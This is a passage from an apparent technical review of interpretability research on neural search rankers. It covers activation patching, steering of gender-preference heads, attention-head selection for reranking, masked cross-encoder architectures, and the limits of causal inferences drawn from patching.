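Finally, they combined the replacements that had done the least damage. Only about a third of the decoder's 72 components still responded to the query, namely cross-attention from layer 7 onwards and the MLPs from layer 18 onwards. Across five models, the rate of ranking a relevant document first was 78% to 94% of the original. Not all the other components were dispensable, though, since 18 MLPs still supplied their average outputs.

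## From locating a component to changing the ranking

Researchers often hope that tracing a ranker's components will help them repair or improve it. If a few heads carry an unwanted preference, a developer could adjust those heads instead of retraining the model. If some connections carry nothing useful, the developer could remove them to save computation. Several teams have tried such edits, some based much more directly on a traced mechanism than others.

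### Tracing a gender preference in five bi-encoders

Chen, de Rijke and Eickhoff traced an unwanted behaviour to particular attention heads and then tried to change it. They used Grep-BiasIR, which contains 118 search queries that do not mention gender. Each query has one relevant and one non-relevant document, and each document has a male, a female and a neutral version, for a total of 708 texts. For "career opportunities nurse", the title of the relevant document recommends nursing as a career for "Men", "Women" or "You".

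The versions did not always line up token by token. The tokenizer splits "moms" in two but keeps "parents" whole, so the researchers replaced "moms" with "mothers". Where the neutral version had no matching word, they inserted one, as in "adult hair loss". As a last resort, they added a filler token.

Many documents scored about the same in all three versions. Where the scores differed, the gendered versions tended to score below the neutral one, and the male version usually scored above the female one.

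For patching, they sorted the tokens into five categories: [CLS], the separator, gendered words, words that also occur in the query, and all other words. Only [CLS] and the gendered words had an effect. They measured it as

$$\text{PE}=\frac{s_{\text{patched}}-s_{\text{receiving}}}{\sqrt{1+(s_{\text{source}}-s_{\text{receiving}})^2}}$$

The added 1 reduces the weight of tiny gaps, but it also means full restoration does not always give a value of 1. Closing a gap of 4 points gives 0.97, but closing a gap of 0.5 points gives only 0.45. Effects are therefore hard to compare between models whose scores have different ranges.

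They then used path patching to work backwards, first from the last residual stream and then from the value vectors of the heads that affect it directly. They counted a head if its effect was at least two standard deviations from the average. The table shows the strongest route between two heads in each model.

| Model | Document vector | Strongest route | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| TAS-B | [CLS] | 4.1 to 5.3 | 0.08 |
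| DistilBERT, question-answer data | [CLS] | 4.1 to 5.3 | 0.07 |
| MiniLM, question-answer data | [CLS] | 4.3 to 5.11 | 0.05 |
| BERT, MS MARCO | Average of all tokens | 10.6 to 11.3 | 0.04 |
| DistilBERT, MS MARCO | Average of all tokens | 4.1 to 5.11 | 0.03 |

Heads 5.3 and 5.11 had the strongest direct effects in TAS-B and both DistilBERT models, and 11.3 and 11.11 stood out in BERT. The head numbers probably match because TAS-B is a DistilBERT model, and DistilBERT's developers initialised it with about every second layer of BERT, including the last. The pattern holds across different training data and ways of forming the document vector, but these four models are too closely related to show that unrelated models develop it too. In MiniLM, the effect was spread over more heads.

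Mean-ablating the heads narrowed the score gaps more evenly once they left out the pairs whose neutral word also occurred in the query.

The heads also attended more to query words in relevant documents than in non-relevant ones. The heads never see the query, so they cannot be matching terms literally. It seems more likely that they collect the words most central to a document's topic, which in a relevant document are often the query's words. If so, a gendered word in a title would pass through the same heads as "nursing", which would make it hard to suppress one without affecting the other.

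### Steering the scores

To change the preference, Chen, de Rijke and Eickhoff used activation steering, which adds a fixed vector to an activation while the model runs:

$$a'=a+\alpha v$$

Here $v$ is the average difference in activation between two versions of the documents, such as male and female, and $\alpha$ sets the strength and direction of the steering. The experiments used values of $\alpha$ from −5 to 5 on 100 randomly chosen documents, and steered either the embedding of the gendered word or the output of the late heads at every position.

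Steering the heads worked as intended. In the DistilBERT model trained on MS MARCO, $\alpha=5$ favoured the female versions and $\alpha=-5$ the male ones. Steering the embeddings in either direction shrank the gap between male and female versions, but it was unclear whether this was systematic neutralisation or noise.

The result for embeddings could arise because adding a large positive or negative multiple of $v$ makes the two words' embeddings point in nearly the same direction. Suppose the embeddings of "men" and "women" are $(-1,2)$ and $(1,2)$, which point 53° apart, so $v=(2,0)$. With $\alpha=5$ they become $(9,2)$ and $(11,2)$, and with $\alpha=-5$ they become $(-11,2)$ and $(-9,2)$. In both cases they point about 2° apart. BERT-type models rescale their vectors, so direction matters more than length, and later layers could hardly distinguish the two words. Such an edit would remove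 the gender gap by overwriting the word, along with anything else the word contributes to the document's meaning.

The study did not measure retrieval quality. It reports changes in score and how often one version outscores the other, so we know that the late heads offer some control over the preference, but not whether a steered model still ranks documents well. Running the steered model on ordinary queries and reporting NDCG@10 alongside the gender gap would answer this. The edit of IDF values in MiniLM is better tested because Lu and colleagues checked general ranking quality.

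Bi-encoders also pose a practical problem, because an edit to a stored document vector applies to every query. Chen, de Rijke and Eickhoff point out that documents about women should rank higher for some queries, such as "ovarian cancer". With a fixed steering vector, the operator can exempt those queries only by also storing the unsteered document vectors.

### Choosing heads by their attention

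Other researchers have improved language-model rerankers without patching them. They put all the candidate documents into one prompt, followed by the query, and rank the documents by how much attention the query's tokens pay to each one. The model doesn't have to generate an answer. For head $h$, the score of document $d$ is

$$s^h(d)=\frac{1}{|q|}\sum_{t\in q}\sum_{j\in d}A^h_{tj}$$

where $A^h_{tj}$ is the attention from query token $t$ to document token $j$. The earliest version of this method, in-context reranking, adds up the scores from all heads. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Query-Focused Retrieval Heads Improve Long-Context Reasoning and Re-ranking*, kept only the heads that pay the most attention to documents known to be relevant, which they call QR heads.

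A head can score well on that measure while paying even more attention to an irrelevant document. Tran and colleagues therefore selected their contrastive retrieval heads, or CoRe heads, with a score that compares the relevant document $d^+$ with the non-relevant ones $d_i^-$:

$$S_{\text{CoRe}}(h)=\frac{e^{s^h(d^+)/\tau}}{e^{s^h(d^+)/\tau}+\sum_i e^{s^h(d_i^-)/\tau}}$$

The temperature $\tau$ controls how sharply the score responds to differences in attention. Suppose $\tau=0.1$ and a query has one relevant document and two non-relevant ones. One head gives the relevant document 0.30 of its attention and the non-relevant documents 0.35 and 0.10. A second head gives the relevant document 0.20 and the non-relevant documents 0.02 each. The QR criterion ranks the first head higher because 0.30 is more than 0.20. The CoRe scores are 0.36 and 0.75, so the contrastive criterion ranks the second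 head higher, since it better separates the relevant document from the other two.

Tran and colleagues averaged this score over 1,000 questions, each with one relevant passage and 49 hard negatives, and kept the top eight heads (of 1,024 in Llama 3.1 8B). The selection was fairly stable, since sets chosen with biomedical, financial or fact-checking data shared at least six of the eight heads with the original set.

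In *Learning to Route Queries to Heads for Attention-based Re-ranking*, Tian, Mo and colleagues (2026) argued that the best heads differ from query to query. For each training query, they searched the 64 best individual heads for a set of up to eight that gave the highest NDCG@10. They then trained a small network, called a router, to predict such a set from the query. The table compares the methods' NDCG@10 on Llama 3.1 8B. The first column of results comes from Tran and colleagues, and the other two from Tian and colleagues. BRIGHT is a benchmark of queries that require reasoning.

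| Heads used | BEIR, 40 candidates | BEIR, 200 candidates | BRIGHT, 100 candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| All heads | 0.502 | 0.485 | 0.162 |
| QR heads | 0.513 | 0.500 | 0.181 |
| CoRe heads | 0.521 | 0.475 | 0.195 |
| Chosen for each query | | 0.505 | 0.198 |

Using fewer than 1% of the attention heads can rank documents clearly better than using all of them, but the two teams disagree about which heads are best. On BEIR, CoRe heads came first in one study and scored below the sum of all heads in the other. The studies used different BEIR subsets and first-stage retrievers, and one reranked longer lists. List length alone is unlikely to explain the reversal, because Tran and colleagues still found CoRe heads ahead with 100 candidates. Choosing heads for each query raised the best fixed set's score by 0.003 to 0.005, a small gain for a method that needs an extra trained component.

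In *HeadRank*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) also trained the selected heads. They multiplied the CoRe score by a factor that penalises heads whose attention is spread over the whole prompt, selected eight heads, and trained the model so that these heads separate documents with neighbouring relevance grades. With only 211 training queries, this raised the average NDCG@10 of the four-billion-parameter Qwen3 from 0.443 with untrained CoRe heads to 0.467. After a first round of training, they had to select the heads again because the attention patterns had shifted. They did not train eight randomly chosen heads in the same way as a control. If those improved as much, it would not matter where the signal was originally located.

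The approach is still in use: *Re$^3$Rank* (2026) also takes document scores directly from the attention of selected heads.

### Whether high-scoring heads are necessary

A high CoRe score shows that a head's attention contains a good relevance signal, but not that the model uses this signal when it writes an answer. In attention-based reranking, the selected heads determine the ranking because the researcher defines each document's score as the attention those heads give it. Zeroing a head's output would not change its attention weights, because the model has already computed them.

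Tran and colleagues removed the last half of the layers and found that reranking quality hardly changed, while latency fell by about 20% and memory use by about 40%. For Llama, the unchanged quality is guaranteed because all eight CoRe heads lie in layers 8 to 14, and layers 16 to 31 cannot affect attention in earlier layers. Mistral is a somewhat better test because two of its eight heads, 16.12 and 18.0, lie in the removed half. The savings are real for both models, but neither result shows whether the model needs these heads to produce a ranking of its own.

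The closest causal test concerns question answering. Zhang, Yin and colleagues disabled the top 32 QR heads in Llama 3.1 8B, about 3% of the total, and the model then failed almost completely to find a fact hidden in a long text. Disabling 32 heads chosen by an older criterion, which measures how often a head copies words from the text into the answer, did much less damage. QR heads are therefore important for retrieving information in that task, and probably for some ranking prompts too. Zhang, Yin and colleagues acknowledge that they do not fully understand what makes these heads effective.

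Other results show that choosing heads by a plausible score can lead to the wrong ones. *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads* (2026) mean-ablates heads in Qwen3 8B during a question-answering test and measures how closely the answers match the correct ones. This match score was 0.401 with all heads intact. Ablating the 50 heads chosen by their contribution to the answer's logits reduced it to zero. Ablating the top five heads chosen on the same test by a token-matching criterion raised it slightly, to 0.428, so at least some of those heads were not helping the model answer.

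*A Broader Look into MLLM's Retrieval Heads* (2026) compares ablating the selected heads with ablating the same number of random heads from the same layers. Researchers could make this comparison for CoRe heads while the language model writes out a ranking or answers "yes" or "no". So far, there is better evidence that the 80 heads Liu and colleagues found by patching are necessary for ranking, because ablating them removed nearly all of Llama's improvement over BM25.

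The two approaches do overlap on one head, 8.11. It stood out in Liu and colleagues' patching at the query positions and is also among Tran and colleagues' eight CoRe heads for Llama 3.1 8B, so it would be a good candidate for an individual ablation.

### Removing connections from a cross-encoder

Vast, Morand and colleagues (2026), in *MICE*, based their edits on a traced circuit. According to Lu and colleagues' account of MiniLM, match information flows from the document to the query words and from there to [CLS]. If that is right, other transfers of information should be dispensable. They blocked these transfers in cumulative steps, by masking the attention between parts of the input:

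- Step 0: the separators receive nothing from other parts of the input, and [CLS] sends nothing to them.
- Step 1: [CLS] also receives nothing directly from the document.
- Step 2: the document also receives nothing from the query.
- Step 3: the query also receives nothing from the document in the early layers.

They applied the first three masks to trained cross-encoders without retraining them, and all four to models they trained with the masks in place. The second model, Ettin, is built on ModernBERT, a newer architecture. The values are average NDCG@10 on MS MARCO and the 2019 and 2020 TREC Deep Learning queries, where BM25 scores 0.425.

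| Mask | MiniLM, not retrained | MiniLM, trained with mask | Ettin, not retrained | Ettin, trained with mask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.649 | 0.638 | 0.619 | 0.610 |
| Step 0 | 0.635 | 0.639 | 0.234 | 0.608 |
| Step 1 | 0.632 | 0.640 | 0.454 | 0.609 |
| Step 2 | 0.497 | 0.630 | 0.390 | 0.601 |

Lu and colleagues studied the unretrained MiniLM, so its results test their account directly. Blocking the path from the document to [CLS] reduced performance by only another 0.003, which supports the claim that [CLS] gets its information through the query words. But blocking the path from the query to the document reduced it by 0.135. The finished model evidently uses that path too, although the proposed circuit has no clear place for it. Some of the drop may come from the mask itself, since the blocked attention has to go to other tokens.

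Training with the mask removed most of the loss. Vast, Morand and colleagues therefore built a new architecture, MICE, which leaves the blocked computation out altogether. The fastest MiniLM version works as follows:

1. The first four layers process the query and the document separately.
2. In the next three layers, the query words and [CLS] attend to the document, whose vectors no longer change.
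3. The last five of the original twelve layers are gone.

This version needs 2.5 times fewer arithmetic operations. It scored a batch of 128 long documents in 241 milliseconds instead of 470, and in 113 milliseconds with the document vectors computed in advance. That fourfold speedup requires storing uncompressed vectors for every token of every document, which would be unrealistic for a large collection.

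Average NDCG@10 fell from 0.641 to 0.625 on the familiar queries and rose from 0.440 to 0.497 on BEIR. The publicly available MiniLM cross-encoder scores 0.495 on BEIR without any masks, so the gain there is less impressive than it looks. A safer conclusion is that MICE maintains quality on unfamiliar data with much less computation. With Ettin, the fastest version needed 2.1 times fewer operations. Its scores fell from 0.624 to 0.605 on the familiar queries and from 0.484 to 0.479 on BEIR.

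Not every design choice followed from the account of the mechanism. MICE performs better when [CLS] can attend to the document, although blocking that attention had been harmless in the masked models. Vast, Morand and colleagues suspect that [CLS] needs this access once the document vectors stop changing.

Another choice did follow from the mechanism. They suspected that processing the document separately for too long overwrites exact-match information, so they added a head that marks identical words. In the version with eight separate layers, the head raised the average on the familiar queries from 0.611 to 0.624. It did not bring comparable gains for Ettin.

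### An edit can work without a complete explanation

A successful edit may reveal little about the original mechanism, as the results for Ettin show. Applying the first mask to the finished Ettin reranker reduced its score to 0.234, far below BM25. Under the account of MiniLM, this mask should be nearly harmless, so that account clearly does not describe this reranker. Yet a model trained with the same mask scored 0.608, almost as high as one trained without it. The edit worked because the model learned another way to rank within the mask's limits.

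As a baseline, Vast, Morand and colleagues trained a MiniLM with a mask that blocks the path from the document to the query, the direction in which Lu and colleagues traced the match signal. This model averaged 0.630 on the familiar queries, the same as with the step 2 mask, which blocks the opposite direction. On BEIR it scored 0.449, compared with 0.490 for step 2 and 0.447 for the unmasked model. A developer can therefore remove either direction and keep most of the quality, so we cannot infer from success after retraining which direction the original model relied on.

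Useful edits show that changing a component changes the ranking, or that the model can do without it. HeadRank and MICE both provide this evidence of control, and so does steering, although without a check on ranking quality. An edit must meet a stricter standard to support an explanation of the existing model. The explanation should predict what the edit will change and what it will leave the same, and researchers should test that prediction before retraining lets the model adapt to the edit.

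Finding where a model stores something also does not guarantee that this is the best place to change it. Zhang, Yin and colleagues call it an open question whether intervening on localised components is crucial in practice. They cite a 2023 study by Hase and colleagues, which reported surprising differences between where causal methods locate a fact in a language model and where editing the fact works. For rankers, a direct test would be to steer heads 5.3 and 5.11, then steer an equal number of other late heads, and compare how much each edit narrows the gender gap for the same loss in NDCG@10.

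## What a patching result proves and where the inference fails

Suppose that copying the output of head 0.9 into the run on the filler version raises TAS-B's score for document A. This shows only that, for the document pairs tested and this measure of the score, restoring the head's output closes part of the gap between the two versions' scores. If the researcher averaged over many pairs, the result holds only on average. It also assumes an exact patch rather than a gradient estimate, and score gaps large enough to divide by.

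Chen and colleagues interpret an effect of 1 as suggesting that an activation carries important information for the score, which is close to what a patching result proves. Their conclusion that TAS-B learns "a latent mechanism for tracking term frequencies" is a much larger claim.

A patch tests only the effect of what differs between the two inputs, so it can miss components that the score depends on. Heimersheim and Nanda give the example of "Angela Merkel is the leader of" and "Joe Biden is the leader of". Patching between them finds components that distinguish the two people, but not components that establish that the answer is a country. Similarly, a head that detects that document A is about weather has nearly the same output with and without the extra "snowfall", so patching it changes almost nothing, even if the head is important to the score.

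### Enough alone or needed together

Take two invented rankers that both score document A at 84 with the extra "snowfall" and at 80 with the filler. Each has two heads, whose outputs $h_1$ and $h_2$ are 1 with the extra word and 0 without it. In the first ranker either head is enough to raise the score, and in the second both are needed:

$$s_{\text{either}}=80+4\max(h_1,h_2),\qquad s_{\text{both}}=80+4\min(h_1,h_2)$$

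| Intervention | Either head is enough | Both heads are needed |
|---|---|---|
| Copy one head into the run without the word | 80 → 84 | 80 → 80 |
| Copy both heads into the run without the word | 80 → 84 | 80 → 84 |
| Copy one head into the run with the word | 84 → 84 | 84 → 80 |
| Copy both heads into the run with the word | 84 → 80 | 84 → 80 |

A researcher who patches one head at a time into the lower-scoring run will find both heads in the first ranker and neither in the second. Patching into the higher-scoring run gives the opposite result. The first direction tests whether a head is sufficient to restore the score, and the second tests whether the head is necessary to maintain it. Heimersheim and Nanda make the same argument with logic gates. The first ranker corresponds to their OR gate and the second to their AND gate.

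In the first ranker, each head has an effect of 1, so the two effects add up to twice the gap. Such redundancy is another possible reason four heads in TAS-B could each appear to restore the whole gap.

Chen and colleagues always copied activations from the document they expected to score higher, so they tested whether a component was sufficient to raise the score. If two heads in TAS-B have to act together, patching either one alone would have shown little. Patching in the opposite direction would only require a second set of runs on the same documents. Their ablations only partly substitute for this, because ablating a head removes everything it carries, not just its response to the extra word.

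A sufficient component may also come late in a longer chain. In another of Heimersheim and Nanda's examples, a model completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An early head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a later neuron responds to the combination. Restoring the neuron's output alone brings back "Prize", because the source run has already completed the earlier steps. Restoring the head alone fails if "Peace" is also missing from the receiving input. But corrupting either the head or the neuron breaks the behaviour. A late head in a ranker may therefore have a large effect even if it only passes on the result of an earlier comparison between the query and the document.

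*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) describes necessity as the claim that, for a particular input, the output would have been different without these components. An average over many inputs does not establish necessity for each one. The paper also points out that other sets of components may be equally sufficient, and recommends patching in both directions as a practical step.

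### Backup components

If either of two heads is enough, ablating one has no effect, however much the model normally uses it. For example, three heads in GPT-2 small help it complete a sentence with the right one of two names. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) report in *Conditional Co-Ablation* that the correct name normally leads the other by 2.57 logits. Ablating the three heads changes this lead by only 0.28, because eight backup heads compensate. Ablating the backups as well does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the individual effects.

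They also proved that a completely dormant backup can look identical to an irrelevant component in the intact model. The two can have the same activation, the same gradient and the same ablation effect. Copying the backup's output from the source run does not help either if the backup is inactive there. The difference appears only after the main component is gone, so Gong and colleagues measure how much a component's ablation effect grows once they have removed a chosen set $S$:

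$$\text{growth}(u)=\text{effect of removing }u\text{ without }S-\text{effect of removing }u\text{ with }S\text{ present}$$

In the first invented ranker, removing the second head doesn't lower the score while the first one works, but lowers it by four points once the first is gone. Removing an irrelevant head doesn't lower the score in either case. In GPT-2, this measure ranked a documented backup above another head with a probability of 0.94, compared with 0.67 for the best method that used only the intact model. Removing other sets of three heads that did similar damage reduced the probability to about 0.40, so the backups respond specifically to the loss of the original three.

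Testing TAS-B in this way would take little compute. Removing heads 0.9, 1.6 and 2.3 leaves 69 heads, so the test would take 140 runs per document.

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, dispute that such components switch on when others fail. They studied language models that judge statements true or false, and gradually changed the signal in the one or two neurons that carried about half of the verdict. A signal strength $\lambda$ of 1 is the normal value, −1 is the value from the opposite statement, and 0 is halfway between. A component that switches on should stay flat and then jump. Instead, the contributions followed a nearly straight line:

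$$E_r(\lambda)=\text{own}_r+\gamma_r\lambda$$

Of 81 later components, 68 had a slope $\gamma_r$ reliably different from zero, and 52 of those slopes were negative. Ahmad and colleagues call a component with a negative slope a counterweight. Suppose one head adds six points to a score and a second head responds by subtracting two. Ablating the first head removes its six points but also stops the second from subtracting two, so the score falls by four. This can be mistaken for the second head compensating for two of the six lost points.

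The straight lines predicted contributions at intermediate strengths quite well, which is good evidence against a sudden switch in these models, though another smooth curve might also fit. In GPT-2's name circuit, seven of the ten testable heads followed the same rule, and all seven were counterweights. This conflicts with the idea that backups are dormant, but whether or not they are, a small ablation effect can understate what a component does.

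Heimersheim and Nanda note that compensation is usually incomplete. In one study it made up for about 70% of the lost effect, so a component that contributes four points would still appear to contribute 1.2. None of this evidence comes from rankers, but Chen and colleagues found heads in TAS-B that lower the score when patched, as heads that offset other components would. Varying the patch strength would be one way to check whether they do.

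### Several circuits for one behaviour

Researchers often describe a set of components as "the" circuit for a behaviour. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) tested whether repeated searches for a circuit find the same one. They used five Pythia language models, with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, and a simple copying task. The model sees five words followed by a target word, then ten distractors, then the same five words again, and has to produce the target.

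The researchers drew the words from four frequency bands, ranging from rarer to more common, and added a control sample that followed the natural frequencies. For each model and condition, they generated three sets of sequences and ran an automated search on each, which gave 75 circuits in total. The search tests connections one at a time and removes those that barely affect the output.

Makou and colleagues found that different circuits performed the same task. In the largest model, only 21% to 27% of the connections appeared in all three circuits from the same frequency band. Yet a circuit's accuracy on data from another sample was 0.990 to 1.017 times its accuracy on its own data.

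Circuits from different frequency bands also looked specialised, but the connections found in only one band improved accuracy on the other bands 81% to 97% as much as on that band. In the four larger models, the connections shared by at least three of the five conditions recovered at least 99% of the full circuit's performance. To check that their tests could detect a real difference, Makou and colleagues trained small models to follow one of two rules depending on a cue. In these models, the circuits differed in both structure and function.

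Keeping every outgoing connection of the selected components, instead of only the selected connections, raised the shared core's accuracy by up to 85 percentage points. Ranker studies usually list whole heads rather than individual connections, so their circuits may look more complete than they are.

Makou and colleagues did not test rankers, and the TAS-B studies chose heads by their individual patching effects rather than by this kind of search. Still, a head's presence in only one of two lists is weak evidence that the mechanisms differ. Testing each set of heads on the other set's documents is more informative. By that standard, the position of the added word matters in TAS-B, because the heads that raise the score when the word is at the end lower it when the word is at the start.

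### When a worse circuit gets a better score

To test a circuit, researchers usually keep its connections intact, replace the signals on all the others and compare the output with that of the full model. They call the closeness of the match faithfulness. In *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked whether the more faithful of two circuits of the same size also reproduces the model's behaviour better on new prompts. For most tasks, they measured this by how often the circuit gave the same answer as the full model.

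They first made alternative circuits by swapping components in and out of known ones. On four tasks with previously studied circuits, the worse circuit scored higher on faithfulness in 4.4% to 7.8% of pairs when they replaced signals from outside the circuit with activations from other prompts. When they used zeros instead, the share reached 53.4% on a task that asks for a later year than the one in the prompt. In those cases, the circuit with the higher faithfulness score was on average 25.5 percentage points less accurate.

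They then compared circuits from four automated search methods. Even with activations from other prompts, choosing by faithfulness gave the worse circuit in 13.2% to 24.4% of pairs, depending on the method.

Geng and colleagues attribute the errors to changes outside the circuit. A head inside the circuit may depend on a steady input from outside it, and replacing that input changes how the head behaves. To test this, they selected 100 persistent errors and restored some of the original outside signals. This reversed the ranking in 96 cases, and in 60 of them restoring about 5% of the groups of connections was enough. This is strong evidence that the replacement contributes to the errors, though the 100 cases were not a random sample of all errors.

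Many of the errors under ordinary replacement were small. The circuits from automated search lost between 0.9 and 2.0 percentage points on average. Each circuit was tested on 100 prompts with three replacements each, so on a task with one answer per prompt, one point is about three answers out of 300. Some of these pairs may be near ties. The large losses when signals were replaced with zeros are harder to dismiss. The behavioural test also replaces outside signals, and Geng and colleagues acknowledge that a circuit can match the model's answers without being its mechanism.

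They too tested no rankers, only GPT-2 small, a four-layer attention-only model and artificial transformers with known mechanisms. The error rates are therefore weak evidence about rankers, but the cause of the errors could well apply to them, because a ranker's heads also depend on signals from the rest of the network. When Vast, Morand and colleagues masked connections thought to be dispensable in the finished Ettin reranker, its ranking quality collapsed. The masked connections may have carried relevance information, or the remaining components may have failed because their inputs had changed.

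Using several tests helps to some extent. Seth, Gosalia and colleagues (2026), in *Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability*, warn that the choice of replacement method can change which search method looks best, so their software reports six diagnostics instead of a single score. But three different output measures can share the same error. When Geng and colleagues compared automatically found circuits on the four studied tasks, all three measures favoured the worse circuit in 1,354 of 15,948 cases.

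### Where a head is and what it does

Patching locates a component that affects the score, but identifying what the component does takes different evidence, which in ranker studies is often a pattern of attention. Lu and colleagues used path patching to locate MiniLM's relevance scoring heads, each of which raised the ranking score by more than 30% when patched, but they inferred the heads' function from attention patterns. In the first version of their paper, they present the BM25-style sum as a hypothesis and treat the later regression as confirmation. Their account of what the heads do therefore depends largely on correlations, even though patching gives causal support for where the heads are.

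Attention weights show which tokens a head takes information from, but not what information it takes. Two heads could each put 90% of [CLS]'s attention on the query's "snowfall". One might copy a signal that the word has a match in the document, and the other might copy the word's topic.

Clear attention patterns don't reliably indicate which heads are important. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) reviews an ablation study of a translation model in which some heads with easily interpreted patterns were dispensable, while some with unclear patterns were critical. A head's function can also vary with the input. Makou and colleagues cite a finding by Franco and colleagues that the same name-completing head in GPT-2 can carry entirely different signals depending on the sentence template.

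Patching only one direction within an activation is an attempt to be more precise, but Makelov, Lange and colleagues (2023) showed in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* that it can create an illusion. Suppose a component outputs two numbers, $(x,y)$, and adds $4y$ to the score. Adding the extra "snowfall" changes its output from $(0,0)$ to $(1,0)$. Since $y$, the only part that affects the score, stays at 0, the actual gap of four points comes from elsewhere in the network.

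Copying the whole output changes nothing, which is correct. But copying only the part along the diagonal direction, $(1,1)$, gives

$$(0,0)+\tfrac{1}{2}(1,1)=(0.5,\,0.5)$$

and raises the score by two points. The patching effect is 0.5, although the component plays no part in the model's normal response. Patching the whole component as well would reveal the problem in this case. Most ranker studies patch whole heads, so the illusion matters mainly for finer work, such as patching single directions or the features of a sparse autoencoder.

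A better test of a proposed function uses inputs on which two explanations make different predictions. In most queries the rarest word is also the most specific one, so a head that appears to follow IDF may be following specificity instead. Adding a rare word with little content to the query, such as "whereupon", would help separate the two explanations. If head 10.1 responds to rarity itself, [CLS] should attend to that word too.

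### One ranking for one user

Someone who searches for "average snowfall nyc" and sees document A above document B may want to know why. In the BM25 example, A leads by 4.36 points, and the formula gives the exact reasons:

| Query word | Contribution to A's lead over B |
|---|---|
| average | +2.19 |
| snowfall | −1.70 |
| nyc | +3.87 |
| Total | +4.36 |

B contains "snowfall" twice, so term frequency for that word favors B. Suppose a neural ranker also scored B higher for the repetition but still ranked A first. Even if researchers perfectly traced the circuit that responds to the repeated word, it would explain why B scores as well as it does, but not why A comes first.

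An average over many documents can also hide differences between them. An average effect of 0.5 can mean that a head restores half the gap in every pair, or all of it in half the pairs and none in the rest. The TAS-B heads were close to the second case, with large effects for highly ranked documents and almost none for those at the bottom. The choice of queries may matter too, since Parry and colleagues used a broader sample and found no single strong head in a bi-encoder.

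Wu and Barez looked for circuits that explain a language model's answer to one prompt. They tested the standard approach on GPT-2 small's name task, limiting each circuit to 1,000 of the model's 32,491 connections. A circuit built for the whole dataset recovered about 65% of the model's performance on that dataset. Circuits built for individual prompts recovered less than 50% on average, even though each had to explain only one prompt. Wu and Barez suggest that gradient estimates for a single prompt are noisy and don't account for how connections work together. Averaging over a dataset lowers the scores of connections that score highly on only a few prompts.

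Harder questions made this worse. On multiple-choice astronomy questions, the standard method needed about 100,000 connections, a quarter of those in Llama 3.2 1B, to do better than a random selection.

Wu and Barez then noticed that a circuit found on a paraphrase sometimes worked for the original prompt when the circuit found on the prompt itself failed. They developed a search that samples several candidate circuits and keeps the best. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, this search found circuits with 1.3% of the model's connections that recovered about 60% of its performance on a question. This shows that a single answer can have a compact explanation. But keeping the best of several candidates tends to overstate the result, and the remaining 40% could include whatever decided the answer in a close case.

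They did not test rankers, where a single-case explanation has to cover at least two documents. For the snowfall query, a researcher could replace "NYC" in document A with a filler, patch between the two versions, and then do the same for the words that matter in document B. Repeating this with a paraphrased query would show whether the explanation depends on the query's exact wording.

### What patching can do with other evidence

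Defenders of the method can reply that controlled pairs are narrow on purpose. Nanda, in *how to think about activation patching*, describes a model as a huge number of circuits, many of them active on any given input. Comparing A with B would involve many of these circuits at once. Comparing two copies of A that differ by one word keeps most of them constant, so the researcher can test one hypothesis at a time. Chen and colleagues likewise present their approach as a framework for testing hypotheses, not as an explanation of individual search results.

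This is a good answer to the complaint that patching does not explain everything about a ranking. Some other objections also apply only to strong claims. For instance, Heimersheim and Nanda say that researchers typically do not claim to have found the smallest possible circuit. Finding a second circuit would therefore refute researchers only if they had claimed that the first was the only one.

Defenders also point out that patching need not stand alone. According to *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook-style account of deep learning theory, strong evidence for a circuit combines four results. Patching restores the behaviour, ablation destroys it, a simpler replacement preserves it, and the effect carries over to held-out examples. The main ranker studies meet this standard to different degrees:

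| Evidence | TAS-B, repeated words | MiniLM, word matching | Llama 3.1 8B, relevance judgments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patching raises the score | Yes | Yes, along specific routes | Yes, but most single heads have small effects |
| Ablation does damage | Yes | Yes | Yes, far more than ablating random heads |
| A simpler replacement works | Not tested | Partly, with a refitted regression | Not tested |
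| The result holds on other data | Not with the word at the start | Another method found mostly the same heads | Ablation also hurts ranking on separate queries |

The MiniLM matching heads have the best support because the second method did not rely on edited documents. The TAS-B result shows why held-out data should vary the conditions as well as the documents. Moving "snowfall" from the end to the start exposed the limit of the claim about the four heads, whereas another 10,000 documents with the word at the end would probably have confirmed the claim again.

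Heimersheim and Nanda distinguish between exploratory patching, which changes one component at a time to find candidates, and confirmatory patching, which tests a complete hypothesis. For a confirmatory test, they recommend a wide range of inputs that vary everything the proposed circuit is supposed to respond to. The researcher then corrupts all the components outside the circuit and checks whether the behaviour remains. For MiniLM, the researcher would vary the number, rarity and position of the matching words and the length of the document, then check whether the proposed heads alone still produce the right score differences. Corrupting the rest of the network changes the inputs to those heads, so the researcher should repeat the test with replacement activations from several other documents and with average activations.
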